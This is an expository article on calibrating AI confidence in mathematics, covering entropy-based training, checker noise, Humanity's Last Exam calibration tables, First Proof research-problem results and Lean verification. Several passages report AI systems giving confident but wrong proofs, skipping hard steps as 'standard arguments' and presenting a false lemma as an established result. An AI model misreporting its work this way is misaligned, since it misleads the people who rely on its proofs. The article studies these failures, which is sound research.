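Whether a single answer is correct is a noisy guide to how uncertain a model should be. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) instead used the spread of several answers to each question. They converted the answers into semantic embeddings, measured the entropy of those embeddings, and fitted a curve that turns entropy into a probability of error. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to state that probability from the question and one answer.

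The training questions came from two factual datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On GSM8K, the entropy version had an ECE of 0.032, compared with 0.333 for a version trained with a Brier reward, but their AUROCs were almost identical (0.667 and 0.669). On the factual questions, the entropy version again had a lower ECE (0.072 against 0.157) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.815 against 0.834).

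The entropy targets therefore improved the level of confidence without making errors easier to detect. They also share a weakness of repeated sampling, because the uncertainty target is low when the model always makes the same mistake on a question. The transfer to mathematics is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one model and one set of fairly easy problems.

### Why mathematics is the easiest place to train

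All these methods need to know which answers are right, at least to fit a curve. A calibration reward teaches the model to predict the checker's verdict, so errors in the checker become errors in confidence. If a checker rejects a share $e$ of right answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones, the best confidence under RLCR is

$$c = p(1-e) + (1-p)f.$$

If the checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model with an 80% chance of being right does best by stating 72% confidence.

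Even in mathematics, Damani and colleagues found that marking errors could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can mark almost perfectly. For HotpotQA, they required an exact match with the reference answer. On a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", and the RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. Exact matching marks this as wrong, although many readers would accept it at least in part.

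Automatic marking also makes success rates easy to measure. Wang and colleagues generated about 1.8 million solutions to build their training targets, far more than people could mark. If a language model judged essays, the judge's mistakes would carry over into the confidence that the trained model reports. Training only on numerical answers also has a drawback, because the reward does not penalize faulty derivations that end in the right number.

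## Confidence of frontier systems on hard exams and research proofs

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, which researchers can retrain or sample thousands of times. There is less public evidence on the strongest commercial systems. It consists mainly of their stated confidence on hard exams and how often they return wrong proofs, or no proof, on research problems.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

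Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 expert-written questions, many in mathematics. Scale Labs' HLE leaderboard reports each model's accuracy and calibration error. The prompt asks for a final answer and a confidence, so the calibration error is based on verbalized confidence. OpenAI's o3-mini grades each answer against the answer key.

The calibration error is a root mean square over bins of similar confidence:

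$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b)^2}.$$

RMS calibration error gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. If half the answers have no gap and the other half have a gap of 0.2, the ECE is 0.10 and the RMS error is 0.14.

The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's figures for several models as of 18 February 2026. The last column below shows roughly what each model's error would have been if it had always stated 100% confidence.

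| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

The more accurate models had lower calibration error, but much of that difference would exist even if every model always reported 100% confidence. Gemini had the highest accuracy, yet its calibration error was only 4 points lower than it would have been with constant 100% confidence. The reduction was about 20 points for Claude and GPT-5 Pro.

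A later version of Scale's leaderboard, whose latest dated update is from September 2026, shows that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. The top model answered 54.8% of questions correctly and had an RMS calibration error of 39. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the RMS error, so the model with an error of 20 had an average confidence of at most 67%.

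The way the questions were chosen makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions, because contributors could submit a short-answer question only if several frontier models got it wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. On an exam that keeps only the 20 it missed, its confidence would still be 80%, but its accuracy would be zero. This effect should be weaker for newer models, which weren't used to select the questions.

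Calibration scores also penalize a model for being confident in a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. According to the wiki article, an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. That finding doesn't cover mathematics, but the published calibration errors combine all subjects.

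### Ten research problems without short answers

A research proof has no answer key, and voting over final answers is of little use when the result is an argument several pages long. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that require such proofs. On 5 February 2026, it released ten problems that its organizers had solved but not published, and allowed about a week for attempts.

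The organizers had also tried AI models themselves. The models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A finished proof was therefore weak evidence that the model had solved the problem.

Google DeepMind's system Aletheia sometimes returned no proof. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of it on different Gemini models and asked mathematicians to judge the results:

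| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

Aletheia solved six problems, counting the better of its two versions on each. The team used its own expertise to choose a preferred solution for each problem, so six out of six does not measure the reliability of a single run. Across both versions, nine of the twelve returned proofs were correct. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, the true rate is probably between 46% and 91%. This range is too narrow because both versions attempted the same problems.

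None of the experts who disagreed about problem 8 said the argument contained an error, but two thought it left out too much detail to count as complete. Whether a written proof is acceptable depends on how much its readers expect it to explain, as well as on whether each step is right.

Some verdicts changed on closer reading. Three experts quickly approved version A's solution to problem 8 before the deadline, but the team later downgraded it to inadequate. The team had also guessed that version B's proof of problem 7 was wrong, then found that it was correct. Anyone measuring calibration on research proofs would have to allow for such labeling errors.

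OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and published attempts at all ten. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that at least five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. It had initially thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but withdrew that view after outside mathematicians examined the proof. These were the company's judgements, not probabilities that the model stated. People also suggested retrying promising strategies, asked the model to expand some arguments after expert feedback, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems.

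### How a system decides to return nothing

In Aletheia, a generator proposes a solution, a verifier checks it for flaws, and a reviser tries to repair them. The loop continues until the verifier accepts a solution, the system reports "No solution found" or time runs out. For First Proof, Feng and colleagues added a final check in which Gemini 3 Deep Think labelled each solution correct, fixable or wrong.

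This final check rejected a proof of problem 3 from version B. It labelled version A's proofs of problems 5 and 7 fixable and rewrote them, but the rewritten proof of problem 7 was still wrong. The check gave no probabilities with its verdicts, which were sometimes mistaken.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) gives a more exact rule for accepting olympiad proofs. An Nvidia Nemotron model writes 128 proofs of a problem and checks each distinct one 64 times. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks remain and all of them give it full marks. If no proof passes after eight rounds of search, the system returns the highest-ranked one anyway, though a stricter system could return nothing.

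Suppose each check wrongly accepts a flawed proof with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all 64 accept it is

$$0.9^{64} \approx 0.001.$$

With 128 flawed proofs, however, the chance that at least one passes all 64 checks is about 14%. The rule also rejects many correct proofs, since a proof that each check accepts with probability 0.99 passes all 64 only 53% of the time.

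Repeated checks help much less when the verifier always misses the same flaw. Version A's proof of problem 7 depended on a divisibility claim about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. The proof used a multiplication rule without establishing the finiteness condition it requires. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 struggled to state precisely why this step fails. An unguided verifier could also wrongly object to a different assumption in the proof, one that specialists take for granted in this setting but that does not hold in general.

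A system can fail to return a proof for reasons other than low confidence. In an example from *Viva La Vida* (2026), three models reviewed a false proof. Two found mathematical flaws, while the third failed because of a technical error. The software recorded all three as rejections, so the result looked like a unanimous mathematical judgement. Aletheia's four unanswered problems also include some where it ran out of time.

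A system that declines to answer can also discard a correct proof. Suppose it has drafted proofs for ten problems, six correct and four incorrect. If its verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 25% of incorrect ones, the system returns on average 5.4 correct proofs and one incorrect one. The share of returned proofs that are correct rises from 60% to 84%, but the system solves 0.6 fewer problems on average.

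Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of errors. If a right proof earns one point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and no proof earns zero, a proof with probability $p$ of being right is worth returning when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a wrong proof does as much harm as a correct one does good, submitting a proof is worthwhile only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a wrong proof does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%. Feng and colleagues withheld doubtful solutions because experts have limited time to check them.

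The First Proof results don't show how many correct proofs Aletheia discarded. To find out, experts would have to grade the drafts it withheld. OpenAI considered its own proofs of problems 4 and 6 likely to be correct, so AI could probably have solved those problems at the time, but OpenAI used a different model and some human help.

### Graded rounds and a penalty for wrong proofs

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the next test themselves. They gave ten new problems to four systems, which worked without human help, and about 30 experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least one system solved seven of the problems, with proofs that needed at most minor revisions.

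No system deliberately declined a problem. The systems returned 39 of 40 proofs, and the other was missing because of a technical fault. The prompt for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro told it to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", which discourages a model from admitting failure. Five of its ten proofs were good enough to count as solutions. The best system was ProofCouncil, built by a team led from ETH Zurich, in which several models check and improve one another's work. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) credits it with six solutions, while First Proof's later figures imply seven.

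The amount of detail in a proof was a poor guide to its reliability. Referees often found that the systems worked through routine steps carefully and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes by calling them "standard arguments". In one rejected proof of problem 3, the system relied on a false lemma that it presented as a result from the literature. Another system, Princeton's Momus, tried to prove the opposite of the right answer to problem 1, but it labeled its solution to problem 2 as partial.

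In a rare numerical forecast, the contributors of problem 8 gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60% to 70% chance of finding the answer and constructing the required map, and a 40% to 50% chance of verifying it clearly and correctly. A single problem can't show whether such forecasts are calibrated, and these came from people rather than from the systems.

A system's own verifier can give a much more favourable result than outside referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems in the second batch by the paper's own criterion. The verifier accepted nine full proofs, and the tenth result was partial. The searches continued beyond the original test, so Ansatz may have solved problems that the earlier systems could not. But the figure measures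 what the verifier accepted, which the paper distinguishes from validation by experts.

For the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof introduced negative scores for wrong proofs to encourage systems to return nothing when unsure. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own (First Proof, 2026). A system built on the open model Kimi K3 made major errors in every proof it submitted, so a scoring penalty alone does not make a system withhold wrong answers.

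First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system Siege left some problems unanswered. If a wrong proof lost as many points as a right one earned, submitting a proof for one of those problems would have raised Siege's expected score only if the proof was more likely to be right than wrong.

### What a computer check settles

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, every step must follow from definitions, stated assumptions and results Lean has already checked. Version A's proof of problem 7 would have failed at the multiplication rule, because Lean would have required a proof of the missing finiteness condition.

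Once Lean accepts a formal proof, small risks of error no longer add up over a long proof. The main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

In January 2026, the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof that resolved problem 728 on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found in the literature. The Lean proof was hard to read, so the paper's author wrote a version in ordinary mathematical prose with help from ChatGPT and checked it by hand. Lean verifies the formal theorem, but a person still has to check that its conditions match Erdős's question.

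A small difference in definitions can change what a theorem means. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers cannot go below zero, so Lean will accept a valid proof that $n-(n+1)$ equals zero for every natural number $n$, even though the value in ordinary arithmetic is −1. Jiang and colleagues' system checks for this kind of change when it translates a problem, as well as for added assumptions, missing cases and weaker conclusions. They warn that a proof can pass Lean's check even when the translated statement has not been compared with the original.

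In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14 others. The true number of errors could be higher, because mathematicians had had little time to read the proofs.

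### Counting the problems that remain unsolved

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results for 372 of them, or about 9%. Without the total, a reader could not tell how often the model succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on this problem: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They also point out that announcements often omit the number of attempts and the extent of human guidance. OpenAI's release included the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

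Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and set a budget of up to $300 per problem before testing whether five AI models could prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the problems (3%), and the other models resolved none.

A system that returns only proofs accepted by Lean declines whenever it finds no such proof, which may be very often. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that its best system resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, and left the other 97% unresolved.

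For such a system, the most useful confidence estimate is the chance of success estimated before the search begins. It would help a mathematician decide where to spend money only if it were higher for the nine problems the system could solve than for the other 344.
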